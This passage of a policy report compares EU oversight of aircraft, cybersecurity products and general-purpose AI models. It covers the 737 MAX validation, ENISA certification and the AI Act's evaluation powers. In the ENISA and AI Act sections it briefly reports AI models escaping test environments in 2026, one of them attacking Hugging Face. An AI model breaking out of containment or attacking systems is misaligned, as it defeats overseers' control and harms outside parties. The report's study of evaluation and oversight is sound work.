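EASA allowed the MAX to return on 27 January 2021, after regulators in the United States, Canada and Brazil. It required new software, so that a single faulty sensor could no longer cause the kind of dive seen in the accidents, as well as new wiring, revised procedures and pilot training. Each aircraft also had to fly once without passengers before returning to service. EASA banned the MAX from a type of landing approach that demands very precise navigation, because simulator tests had not fully shown that the aircraft could fly it safely after a sensor failure. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reported that some member states had issued their own bans and had not yet lifted them.

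### What has changed in validation

Before the crashes, the two regulators were moving towards relying more on each other. In September 2017, six months after approving the MAX, they signed Revision 6 of the procedures to make more use of each other's expertise, according to ISHN's *U.S., Europe update aviation safety agreement* (2017). Revision 7 still commits them to reducing the validating authority's work.

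The clearest changes are in the lists of safety emphasis items. In April 2022 the FAA added human factors and the use of dissimilar components in critical systems to its list for large European aircraft. Dissimilar components protect against one design error disabling every copy. EASA has added system safety requirements to its list for American aircraft. These subjects closely match the MAX's weaknesses, and listing them gives each regulator grounds to examine them.

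The rule on novelty would still be a weak safeguard against another case like MCAS. Boeing had already used an earlier version of MCAS on a tanker based on the 767. The joint review considered the 737 version different enough that Boeing should have presented it as new. Under Revision 7, existing technology does not automatically count as novel when a manufacturer first uses it on another aircraft line. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a function like MCAS was familiar, and EASA would have to accept the FAA's classification. The 2025 amendment did not change the rules on classification.

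EASA may nevertheless be using its existing powers more fully. Sassofia (2026), a training company, writes on its blog that the agency is much more closely involved in critical areas of new Boeing programmes such as the 777X than it might be in Canadian projects. This is weak evidence, and the hours EASA records for each validation would be a better test. If the change is real, it depends mainly on how EASA's managers use their discretion, so it could fade without any change to the rules.

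### Which failures came from reliance

EASA missed MCAS because the FAA had missed it and EASA relied largely on others to point out what it should examine. This reliance also helps to explain why, after the Lion Air crash, EASA adopted the FAA's order within a day. If EASA had done its own analysis then, it might have grounded the aircraft, though the FAA had better access to Boeing and still judged new instructions to be enough.

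The FAA did not examine the MCAS safety documents itself because it had delegated that work, a mistake it would have made even if EASA had not existed. Poor information worsened both this problem and the reliance on the FAA's certificate. Given an incomplete and outdated description of MCAS, even a large, independent team could have missed the problem unless it had tested the function directly. The assumption about pilots' reactions came from the FAA's own guidance, so any regulator using that guidance would probably have made the same error.

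Opponents of full duplication usually argue that it would cost far more and might still have missed the fault. The MAX case gives this argument some support. According to the joint review, the American, European and Canadian regulators had each already reviewed Boeing's methods for preventing design errors in complex systems, apparently as part of the original approval. EASA had also looked at the wiring rules and the airspeed procedure before 2017, but found serious problems with both only after the crashes. By then it knew what kind of fault to look for, which no regulator would have known in 2017.

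EASA made some of its most useful discoveries by running its own tests, such as the simulator sessions in which its pilots got different results from Boeing's. A few such tests on functions that can move the flight controls would take much less work than examining the whole aircraft again. EASA would have to choose some of them itself, regardless of what the manufacturer or the FAA had called new. The present procedures make that difficult, because the FAA is supposed to challenge any subject outside the ten criteria. Letting each authority choose a few tests freely would still avoid most of the duplicated work, and would make it less likely that every regulator misses a problem because one did.

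## How the EU cybersecurity agency supports national authorities

EASA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and the medicines agency's committee can recommend against a drug. ENISA has no comparable power over digital products, although member states must accept one another's cybersecurity certificates.

### What ENISA may and may not do

The EU founded its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in 2004 and gave it a permanent mandate, more resources and new tasks in 2019, according to the law firm Roschier's summary, *Cybersecurity Act*. The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), Regulation (EU) 2019/881, governs the agency. ENISA advises EU institutions and governments, trains officials, runs exercises and prepares certification schemes. It must avoid duplicating what member states already do.

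ENISA provides much of its help only on request. After a serious cyberattack, it can help assess the damage or support a technical inquiry if at least one member state asks. When it analyses incidents on its own initiative, it relies on public information and whatever states choose to share. A government that wants to handle an attack privately can therefore keep most of the details from ENISA.

ENISA issues no certificates for products and has no enforcement powers. Each member state must designate a national cybersecurity certification authority, which can demand information from laboratories and certified companies, audit them, enter their premises and impose penalties. A state can designate another state's authority if that state agrees, so a small country can hand its supervision to a neighbour, whereas in aviation it can transfer duties to EASA.

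ENISA is much weaker than EASA, although both are subject to the same Meroni limit on agencies' discretion. This is probably because cybersecurity overlaps with national security, which EU law leaves to the member states. France's cybersecurity agency, for instance, is part of the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. Governments are reluctant to let an EU body examine products that protect their secrets, and they may feel the same about AI models with strong hacking abilities.

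### How the EU writes a certification scheme

A certification scheme sets out which products it covers, how laboratories must test them and what a certificate means. The first scheme the EU adopted under the Cybersecurity Act, the EUCC, covers digital products such as smart cards, passport chips and devices for electronic signatures.

The Commission starts the process by asking ENISA for a draft, normally on a subject from the Commission's published work programme. The member states' authorities can also ask for one through the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, where they meet with the Commission as chair. ENISA may refuse the group's request but must give reasons.

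ENISA then consults the public and sets up a working group of experts from national administrations, EU bodies and industry. The certification group gives an opinion on the draft. ENISA must take "utmost account" of this opinion, but can send its draft to the Commission even if the group objects or gives no opinion. The Commission decides whether to turn the draft into binding law. Before it does, a committee of member states' representatives votes on the text, and a large enough majority against it normally blocks it.

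The Commission adopted the EUCC on 31 January 2024, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), nearly five years after the Cybersecurity Act became law, even though ENISA could use an existing method. The EUCC uses the Common Criteria, international standards for evaluating the security of IT products, which several European countries had applied in their own schemes for many years.

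The new scheme replaced those national schemes on 27 February 2025. Companies that had already applied under a national scheme had until February 2026 to finish. Member states may not create new national schemes for products that a European scheme covers.

### How a passport chip gets its certificate

A company that wants an EUCC certificate for a passport chip first writes a security target, a document that sets out the security requirements it claims the chip meets. It can write the requirements itself or adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set for a whole category of products. The laboratory tests the chip against the security target, so a certificate can show little about the chip's security if the company made few or weak claims. Under the Cybersecurity Act, an assurance level indicates how thoroughly a product was evaluated but "does not measure the security" of the product. Buyers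 therefore need to read the security target to see what the company claimed.

The company also chooses an assurance level. At the "substantial" level, the laboratory looks for publicly known weaknesses and tests whether the security functions work, assuming attackers with limited skill and resources. At the "high" level, it also runs penetration tests, in which testers try to break in as a skilled attacker would. The Act allows schemes to include a "basic" level, at which manufacturers may assess their own products, but the EUCC leaves this level out and bans self-assessment.

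Next, the company gives the laboratory the chip, its documentation and, where necessary, its source code. The laboratory must run its own functional tests and a vulnerability assessment, and it records its findings in a technical report. It may reuse results from an earlier certification if it can confirm that they are authentic and still meet the requirements. If the chip is built around a component that already has a certificate, the laboratory that evaluated the component must share the relevant information with the one testing the chip. This lets two laboratories in different countries split the work without taking each other's results on trust.

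A certification body then checks that the laboratory's report matches the evidence and that the laboratory applied the standards correctly. It issues the certificate only if no objection remains after the tests and its own review. Both organisations are conformity assessment bodies, which means a national accreditation body has confirmed that they are competent to test or certify products.

| Stage | Who acts | ENISA's part |
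|---|---|---|
| Drafting the scheme | ENISA, with national and industry experts | Leads the work |
| Adopting the scheme | The Commission, after a vote by member states | None |
| Claiming security properties | The manufacturer | None |
| Testing | An accredited laboratory | None |
| Issuing a "substantial" certificate | An accredited certification body | Publishes the certificate |
| Issuing a "high" certificate | A national authority, or a body it has authorised | Publishes the certificate |
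| Supervising and penalising | National authorities | None |
| Reviewing national authorities | Other national authorities and the Commission | May take part |

A private company can act as the certification body at the "substantial" level, but at the "high" level the Act reserves the decision for the national authority. The authority can issue the certificate itself, approve each certificate another body proposes to issue, or give that body a general delegation to issue them. Before authorising a laboratory or certification body for this level, the authority interviews its staff and reviews at least one pilot project. The authorisation covers only named categories of product. A system for AI models could use the same method to admit a national AI institute for hacking tests while the institute was still learning to test for biological risks.

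The Common Criteria divide vulnerability testing into five levels, and the EUCC counts the top three as "high". A laboratory can normally use levels 4 and 5 only for products with a detailed evaluation method that European authorities have already agreed. Passport chips qualify because smart cards and similar devices have such a method. For a product without one, the certifier has to propose a method, justify the exception and wait for the national authority's approval. Few tests of general-purpose AI models would currently meet the requirement for an agreed method.

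The certificate is valid in every member state, normally for no more than five years. Certification is voluntary unless EU or national law requires it, so a company may sell most products without a certificate, which it could not do with a medicine or an airliner. Where certification is voluntary, the scheme's influence depends on whether buyers ask for certificates.

Manufacturers normally pay commercial laboratories to test their products, so a laboratory that finds too many faults risks losing customers. A separate review by a certification body reduces the risk of lenient testing, but that body may also earn its income from applicants, so national supervision has to address the remaining risk.

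### After the certificate

Every chip the company sells under the certificate must be identical to the one the laboratory tested. The company must watch for new vulnerabilities and analyse any that could affect the chip. If a vulnerability probably undermines the certificate, the company reports it and proposes a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate. The body can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. If the flaw is serious and the company cannot fix it, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

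Software changes more often than chips do, so the requirement that products be identical is awkward for software. In December 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the rules on certifying a series of products and on "assurance continuity", the procedure for keeping a certificate's assurance up to date when a product changes. The developer of an AI model that changes every few weeks would need such a procedure from the start.

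National authorities must check at least 4 per cent of EUCC certificates each year, chosen according to risk. At that minimum rate, an authority would check at most a fifth of certificates in five years. The certification body that issued the certificate carries out the review with help from the original laboratory, so the organisations that made a mistake are often the first to look for it. The authority can open its own investigation if it has good reason to think that a product no longer complies.

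### How national authorities review one another

A weak authority in one country can affect all the others, because they have to recognise the certificates issued under its supervision. The Cybersecurity Act therefore requires peer review. At least two authorities from other member states, together with the Commission, examine each national authority at least once every five years. ENISA may take part but does not lead.

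The reviewers check how the authority supervises laboratories and certification bodies, and whether staff who issue "high" certificates have the right expertise. If the authority both issues certificates and supervises others, they also check that it keeps the two jobs strictly separate. The certification group examines the results and can issue recommendations. It may publish a summary, but the Act does not require it to.

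The EUCC adds a separate peer assessment for certification bodies that issue "high" certificates, also at least every five years. The assessors read the body's procedures and normally visit its premises. For smart cards and other specialised fields, they also visit the laboratories and interview the evaluators about specific attack methods. The body can comment on the draft report and must commit to a schedule for fixing any shortcomings. If it does not fix them in time, the certification group can issue a negative opinion, which ENISA publishes with the report.

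Publishing a negative opinion should have some effect, since buyers can see which body issued a certificate. But only the national authority, not the group, can withdraw the body's authorisation, and that authority may have approved the body in the first place. In the five years between reviews, a body could also issue many poor certificates that every member state had to recognise. A similar system for AI models would need more frequent reviews, because the methods change much faster than those for smart cards.

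Peer assessment still suits shared evaluation in one respect, because the assessors judge whether a laboratory can do the work. For countries that must rely on the laboratory, this is more useful than a second opinion on a single product. In the medicines network, by contrast, national authorities monitor the quality of their own assessments, and other countries see mainly the reports.

### Why the cloud scheme stalled

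In 2019 the Commission asked ENISA to draft a scheme for cloud services, which let companies and governments store data and run software on someone else's computers. ENISA published a first draft in December 2020. Governments then disagreed about whether the scheme should consider a provider's nationality, and it stalled.

France and its allies wanted to limit the highest level to providers that had their headquarters in the EU and were free of foreign control. They worried that foreign laws, especially American ones, can force a company to hand over data even if it stores the data in Europe. France already had similar rules in SecNumCloud, its national certification scheme. The Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were among the countries that objected. They feared the rules would shut out Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate the market, and leave customers with fewer and weaker services.

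A draft from early 2024 dropped the ownership rules and required providers to disclose where they keep data and which laws apply to them. Airbus, Deutsche Telekom, Orange and other European companies criticised this version for leaving sensitive data exposed. ENISA's drafts could not satisfy both sides, because the two sides disagreed about policy rather than about how to test a service.

A laboratory can establish whether a provider encrypts data correctly, but not how likely an American court is to demand the data or how much Europe should pay to avoid that risk. The dispute also involved industrial interests, because strict ownership rules would have brought business to European cloud companies.

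A European scheme replaces national ones for the same services, so France could have lost its own stricter certification if the European scheme had no ownership requirements. If it had them, the Netherlands would have had to accept a top level that excluded providers it trusted. Governments had much less to give up when they merged their Common Criteria schemes, because they had already worked with nearly the same method for years.

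ENISA could do little to break the deadlock. It can send a draft to the Commission without the national authorities' approval, but governments still vote before the Commission can adopt it. A shared scheme for evaluating AI models could stall in the same way if it included rules on which countries' developers Europe should trust. It would be more likely to be adopted if it covered only what evaluators can test and left that question to governments.

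### The proposal to revise the Act

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a law to replace the Cybersecurity Act, in *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026). The law would continue certification and create a separate framework for supplier risks, which the cloud scheme had mixed with certification.

Under that framework, the Commission could designate countries that raise cybersecurity concerns and classify suppliers under their control as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). These suppliers would lose access to EU funding and public contracts, and operators of critical services might have to remove equipment already bought from them. ENISA would not make these decisions.

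The proposal would also speed up certification by setting a default of 12 months for developing a scheme. Companies could use certificates to show that they comply with other EU laws, and could have their overall security certified as well as their products, according to Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026). A year looks optimistic, since the EUCC took far longer even though it had a ready-made method. It may be realistic for a narrow scheme that governments already agree on.

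ENISA's role would grow mainly in day-to-day operations. It would issue early warnings, help companies recover from ransomware (software that locks their data until they pay) and run a single entry point where companies report incidents. The entry point comes from a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus. On 21 October the governments agreed their position on changes to cyber reporting rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Certification would stay voluntary, according to Mondaq's *A New EU Cybersecurity Package Is Here, But What's Really Changing?* (2026).

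In April 2026, 19 governments, including Germany, France and Italy, resisted parts of the revision. They wanted national authorities to keep the leading role in assessing risks and certifying products, according to *ЕС хвърля 52 милиона евро срещу тези престъпници* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт that drew on documents cited in the international press. France and Germany have large cybersecurity agencies, so they have the most influence to lose if ENISA grows.

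The Council's progress report of 22 May recorded a more basic objection from several member states, which doubted that the EU has the power to exclude suppliers at all and asked the Council's lawyers to examine the legal basis. They gained support from an opinion by an Advocate General, an adviser to the Court of Justice, in a case about an Estonian telecoms operator. She considered that only member states can decide what their national security requires, but her opinion does not bind the Court.

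In July, Mondaq expected Council working parties to discuss the proposal in September under the Irish presidency and thought a political agreement was possible before the end of the year. The legal dispute made that timetable uncertain. The 2019 Act still defines what ENISA can do until a new law takes effect.

### Incident teams and vulnerability reports

Besides its certification work, ENISA helps member states respond to cyberattacks. Each state has a computer security incident response team, a group of specialists who help organisations during an attack. ENISA runs the secretariat of the network that connects these teams. It encourages them to exchange information, advises them on specific threats if they ask, and passes warnings between the technical teams and political decision-makers in a crisis. Every two years it organises a large exercise to test how well they work together.

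The network has no central team that takes over from national ones. This suits incident response, because the people who know the affected hospital or power company usually work in the same country. But it causes problems when a government cannot help others without revealing something about its own weaknesses. The Cybersecurity Act relies on voluntary sharing, which works best between teams that already trust each other.

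The Cyber Resilience Act is a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products. From 11 September 2026, it requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect the security of their products. ENISA is responsible for the reporting platform. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

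Each report goes to a national response team and ENISA at the same time, and the national team passes it on to teams in other countries where the product is on sale. The national team can delay this in exceptional cases, for example if the details would help attackers before a fix exists. These countries all get the same warning, but ENISA is not responsible for the response. AI developers could report dangerous abilities discovered after a model's release in a similar way, although the authorities receiving the reports would need staff who can reproduce the findings.

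### The long wait for Mythos

In 2026 ENISA began testing AI models itself, which its certification role had never required. The change began in April, when Anthropic limited access to its AI model Mythos to about 40 partner organisations, none of them in the EU, according to the Slovak news report *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (Info.sk, 2026).

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and called for ENISA to get access to the model. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing because of the short notice, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Commission officials met the company in San Francisco in late May and obtained an offer of access for ENISA,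 which the Commission confirmed on 1 June.

The offer left the terms open. Info.sk reported that one unresolved question was what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. Access is a difficult issue with a model that searches for security flaws, because if ENISA uses it to examine European software while it runs on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could learn about the same weaknesses. British evaluators face a similar problem, but they can draw on a closer intelligence relationship with the United States.

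Months of negotiation over the type and scope of access followed. The White House added to the difficulty by restricting foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, and foreign institutions' access remained uncertain even after it eased the restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was more than three months after the offer and five months after the first announcement. Like Britain's institute, ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

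OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra much sooner, about a week after launching it on 3 September with warnings about its hacking abilities. The contrast shows how far ENISA's access depends on each company's willingness to cooperate and on the American government's position at the time. Even this was too late for ENISA's tests to influence how OpenAI released the model.

ENISA got the model through negotiation, and Article 55 of the AI Act sets out developers' duties, so Clubic's description of the handover as one of the first practical uses of that article is doubtful. The AI Office's power to demand access became enforceable on 2 August and may have strengthened the Commission's negotiating position in the last weeks of the talks, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

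ENISA could nevertheless be useful to the AI Office as a technical partner. Pisonero Hernández reported in June, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, that ENISA already supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, and that department's cybersecurity unit. The rest of Europe will gain more from ENISA's tests if its agreements with the companies let it share results with national authorities. Otherwise, each authority would still have to negotiate its own access.

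### The July plan and the tests of Chinese models

On 7 July, while the Mythos talks continued, the Commission published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. According to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026), the plan offered mostly recommendations. Some parts give ENISA new work, but by October the agency had done more to test models than to build the shared system the plan describes.

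| Work | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | Confirmed by the Commission in September |
| Tests of Chinese open-weight models | Under way at ENISA and the Joint Research Centre |
| Joint testing platform | Assigned to ENISA and the Joint Research Centre |
| Blueprint for structured access | Announced in July |
| EU capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity | Announced in July, due to operate in 2027 |

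The blueprint, which the Commission is to write with ENISA, would set conditions under which public and private organisations in Europe could use advanced AI for cybersecurity, according to The Brussels Times. Common conditions could spare a hospital or a national authority the months of negotiation that Mythos required. But the blueprint would not oblige an American company to offer its model, and the US government could still forbid it to do so. The blueprint would help most if developers agreed to it in advance.

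ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, are to build a secure platform for testing AI for cybersecurity. It would include simulated environments, so that a model can attack a practice network without reaching a real one. The two bodies would also tell operators in finance, energy, health, transport and public administration what they learn about using AI safely. Escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 have shown that building a secure platform is difficult.

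Both bodies were already testing models before the platform was ready. In October three EU officials described experiments with Chinese models to Politico, according to *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a summary of Politico's report on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. These models are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the numerical values that make them work, so anyone can download and run them.

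A Commission spokesman confirmed that the Joint Research Centre was evaluating Chinese models as part of a wider study comparing their abilities, performance, limitations and risks with those of leading American and European models. The centre was running the Chinese models on its own secure computers, had not negotiated special access with their developers, and was also looking at possible scientific uses. The Commission did not plan to use the Chinese models for its own work. ENISA's director said in an interview that his agency was also testing Chinese systems, alongside the models it had received from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Neither body's results appeared in the report.

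Open-weight models avoid the obstacle that held up the Mythos tests. ENISA can download a model, inspect its internals, train it further and repeat tests as often as it likes, and no company or government can withdraw its copy. National authorities could do the same with their own copies and compare results, so these models are a good starting point for sharing work. However, people who want to misuse an open-weight model can also download it before it has been evaluated.

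## How the EU evaluates AI models under the AI Act

ENISA got access to AI models through negotiation, whereas the AI Act lets the Commission demand it. The Act leaves most of the testing to the company that developed the model. No public body has to approve a general-purpose AI model before release, although an aircraft design needs a type certificate and a medicine needs an authorisation. The AI Office, which exercises the Commission's powers over these models, supervises developers' testing and can evaluate a model itself in certain circumstances.

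Developers' duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The table shows who now performs each function for a model with systemic risk.

| Function | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Writing the method | The developer, usually following the Code of Practice |
| Testing | The developer and outside evaluators it chooses, or the AI Office if it opens its own evaluation |
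| Reviewing | The AI Office, advised by the scientific panel |
| Deciding | The developer decides on release, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| Paying | The developer for its own tests, the EU budget for the Commission's |

### What developers must do themselves

A developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. Most of these developers have signed the Code of Practice, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The code requires signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model, along with any reports from the outside evaluators, as the Commission explains in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial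 Intelligence* (2026).

The developer chooses these evaluators, much as a chip manufacturer chooses its laboratory. But no certification body has to review their reports, and the developer can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to respond.

A company can also meet its obligations without signing the code. According to Christoph, the Commission warns such companies in its guidelines to expect more requests for information and to supply more detail. Christoph names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed.

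The AI Office supervises developers mainly through what it calls technical compliance dialogues about how they assess and reduce risks. It describes these as "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. These talks are quick and can improve a company's methods before anything goes wrong, but outsiders have little way of judging how demanding they are.

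### When the Commission may evaluate a model

The Act gives the AI Office three main powers over developers, in increasing order of severity. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate the model (Article 92), and require the developer to comply with its obligations or add safeguards (Article 93). In the most serious cases, Article 93 also allows it to require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

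Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes. It can check whether a developer is meeting its obligations, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after the scientific panel has issued a formal warning, known as a qualified alert. Christoph's summary makes the alert sound like a precondition, but the words "in particular" suggest that the office can investigate without one. In both cases, the office must first consult the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state.

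Testing a model for compliance is therefore a fallback for when documents are not enough. If a developer misjudges its model but describes it fully and clearly, the office has little reason to test it on this ground. Boeing's documents on MCAS were incomplete, and even that did not prompt the FAA to look harder. The power to investigate systemic risks is a better safeguard because it does not depend on gaps in the developer's documents.

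The AI Office has also opened confidential channels through which people who work with developers, and companies that build products on their models, can report problems, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101 of the Act, the same ceiling applies to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1 per cent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

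The Commission comes closest to refusing approval when it orders interim measures, which can keep a model off the market. It can do this only in urgent cases, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a first examination suggests that the developer has broken the law. The Commission has to make the case for stopping the model, whereas for a medicine the burden is on those who want it approved.

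Lawmakers and the Commission disagree about how early these powers apply. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. An EU spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Even on his reading, the Commission could act during testing only after a developer had lost control. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026).

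### What access the Commission can demand

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of an Article 92 evaluation. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Article 92 powers took effect.

To get access, the Commission adopts a decision that tells the developer what to provide, by what technical means and by when. It can ask simply to send queries through an interface, or it can ask for much more:

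- the source code
- the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs
- every form of access that the company gives its own employees

Access can range from black-box to white-box. The developer must not impose technical or other limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity. Tests of AI agents can require very large numbers of queries, so a slow connection could use up most of the time available. The regulation does not mention "helpful only" versions, but the Commission could probably ask for one under the rule on employee access if the developer's staff use it.

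The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. A developer that could read the queries might work out which tests the Commission uses and train its next model to pass them. Evaluators who test a model's hacking skills on European software would also have reason to keep their queries private.

Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot routinely ask for everything. The regulation sets no minimum period of access, so evaluators are not guaranteed time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But the Commission can set a suitable period in each decision, and would be wise to do so.

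American export controls are a more serious limit. They delayed the EU's access to Mythos by months, and an EU official told AFP, in a report published by The New Indian Express, that this could happen again. The AI Act binds the developer but cannot change what the American government allows. If EU and American rules conflicted, a company would have to break one or the other, and the Commission's strongest response would be to keep the model off the European market. That would protect Europeans from some uses of the model, but the Commission would still not learn what the model can do.

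### Who may test on the Commission's behalf

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. The regulation refers to experts' ownership and management, so it evidently expects to appoint organisations as well as individuals. When it judges their independence, it must consider:

- whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, staff or resources with a developer
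- whether the expert has already carried out evaluations for the Commission
- whether the expert has had a contract with the developer in question, or any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months

Each expert must also declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. A developer can object to an expert in writing. The Commission can end an appointment if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the developer's objection clearly proves that the expert does not qualify.

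The Commission must consider an expert's recent contracts with developers, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The Commission probably needs this discretion because the Code of Practice encourages developers to hire outside evaluators, so the most experienced evaluators are likely to have worked for a developer in the past year. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models, and there are already few of them. But each time the Commission accepts an evaluator with such a contract, the developer's rivals and critics can question the result.

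The medicines agency's rule on earlier scientific advice is firmer because it allows an exception for only one of the two rapporteurs. The Commission could copy this by appointing two experts for a model and requiring at least one to have no recent contract with any developer.

The regulation provides four ways to appoint experts. The Commission has not published any results, so the drawbacks in the table are inferred from how each route works.

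| Route | How it works | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | Experts apply, and the Commission chooses by criteria set out in the call | Too slow for an urgent case |
| Standing list | The Commission picks from experts who answered an earlier call, with no further selection | The list can become outdated as methods change |
| Scientific panel | The Commission appoints panel members directly | Members are individuals and may have no laboratory |
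| Procurement | The Commission buys the evaluation under the EU's financial rules | Tenders take time and favour established firms |

A standing list could become the most useful of these for sharing work, because the Commission could vet several laboratories in advance and give each a different part of an evaluation. The regulation allows this but does not require the Commission to set up a list or use more than one expert.

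### The scientific panel

The scientific panel gives the AI Office independent advice. Like the medicines agency's main committee, it has members from many countries, but it works very differently. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules.

The Commission selects up to 60 experts for the panel after an open call. The panel now has 60 members and first met shortly before August 2026. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have at least one and at most three nationals on the panel, provided that suitable people apply and the panel as a whole covers the necessary fields. At least four fifths of the members must come from these countries, so up to 12 can come from elsewhere. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run the secretariat.

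Members sit in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or national authorities. Unlike members of the medicines committee, they have no national assessors to call on, and they may not delegate the work. The nationality rule therefore spreads seats among countries without dividing the work among their authorities. For example, a German member does not come with access to a German laboratory, and Germany does not have to accept that member's view.

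For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors after consulting the panel's chair. The title comes from the same tradition as in the medicines network, but here it means one expert with two colleagues, who mostly have other jobs. Three people can review a developer's report and identify weaknesses in its methods, but they could hardly run a full set of tests. The Commission can separately appoint a member to carry out an Article 92 evaluation. If that could affect the member's impartiality in a panel task, someone else takes over the task.

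The panel's most important power is to issue a qualified alert when it suspects a systemic risk. This takes a majority of all members (31 of 60). Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. The office can ask for more information before the two weeks start. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, and a rapporteur and two contributors advise the Commission on the measures.

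Gathering evidence for an alert is harder. The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but only a rapporteur can make the request, with the support of at least a third of the members (20 people). The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the information. The AI Office can refuse the request. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors see what the developer sends.

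A member of the scientific panel can start preparing an alert alone but would need an appointment as rapporteur before asking for a developer's documents. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so preparing an alert on one's own initiative is unpaid. The panel can still react to published research or to an incident, but the rules make it poorly suited to finding dangers that a developer has not disclosed. The Commission has good reasons to protect trade secrets, but paying for this work would not weaken that protection.

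National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products already on sale, can ask the panel for help in enforcing the Act. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, considering the panel's workload and whether all member states have fair access to it. If the Office approves the request, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. This could help a small country with no AI specialists of its own. However, these authorities mostly supervise AI systems, such as a recruitment tool built on someone else's model, while the AI Office supervises the general-purpose models. The panel's help therefore supports the authorities' own work but does not involve them in evaluating the models.

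### How many people do the work

In June 2026 Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández. The Next Web wrote in late July that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people. The two figures are probably for the same unit, either at different times or with staff counted differently. By either count, about 40 people oversee developers across all the systemic risks that the Commission has identified.

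AP reported on 31 July that the office was expanding by 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 had been new, the office would have grown to about 180 people, but The New Indian Express put it at around 125 in October. AP's figure is very close to the size of the safety unit, so it may refer to the existing team taking up its new powers.

In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. All the later figures suggest that it had still not reached that target by the summer of 2026, which supports the complaints about slow recruitment. Five members of the European Parliament warned in a May 2026 letter that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose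 models, about four times as many as the present safety unit has.

EASA's review of the Boeing 737 MAX involved about 20 experts. A review of that size would occupy half of the AI Office's safety unit. Testing an AI model takes less time, but new models appear every few months and the unit has to follow several companies at once.

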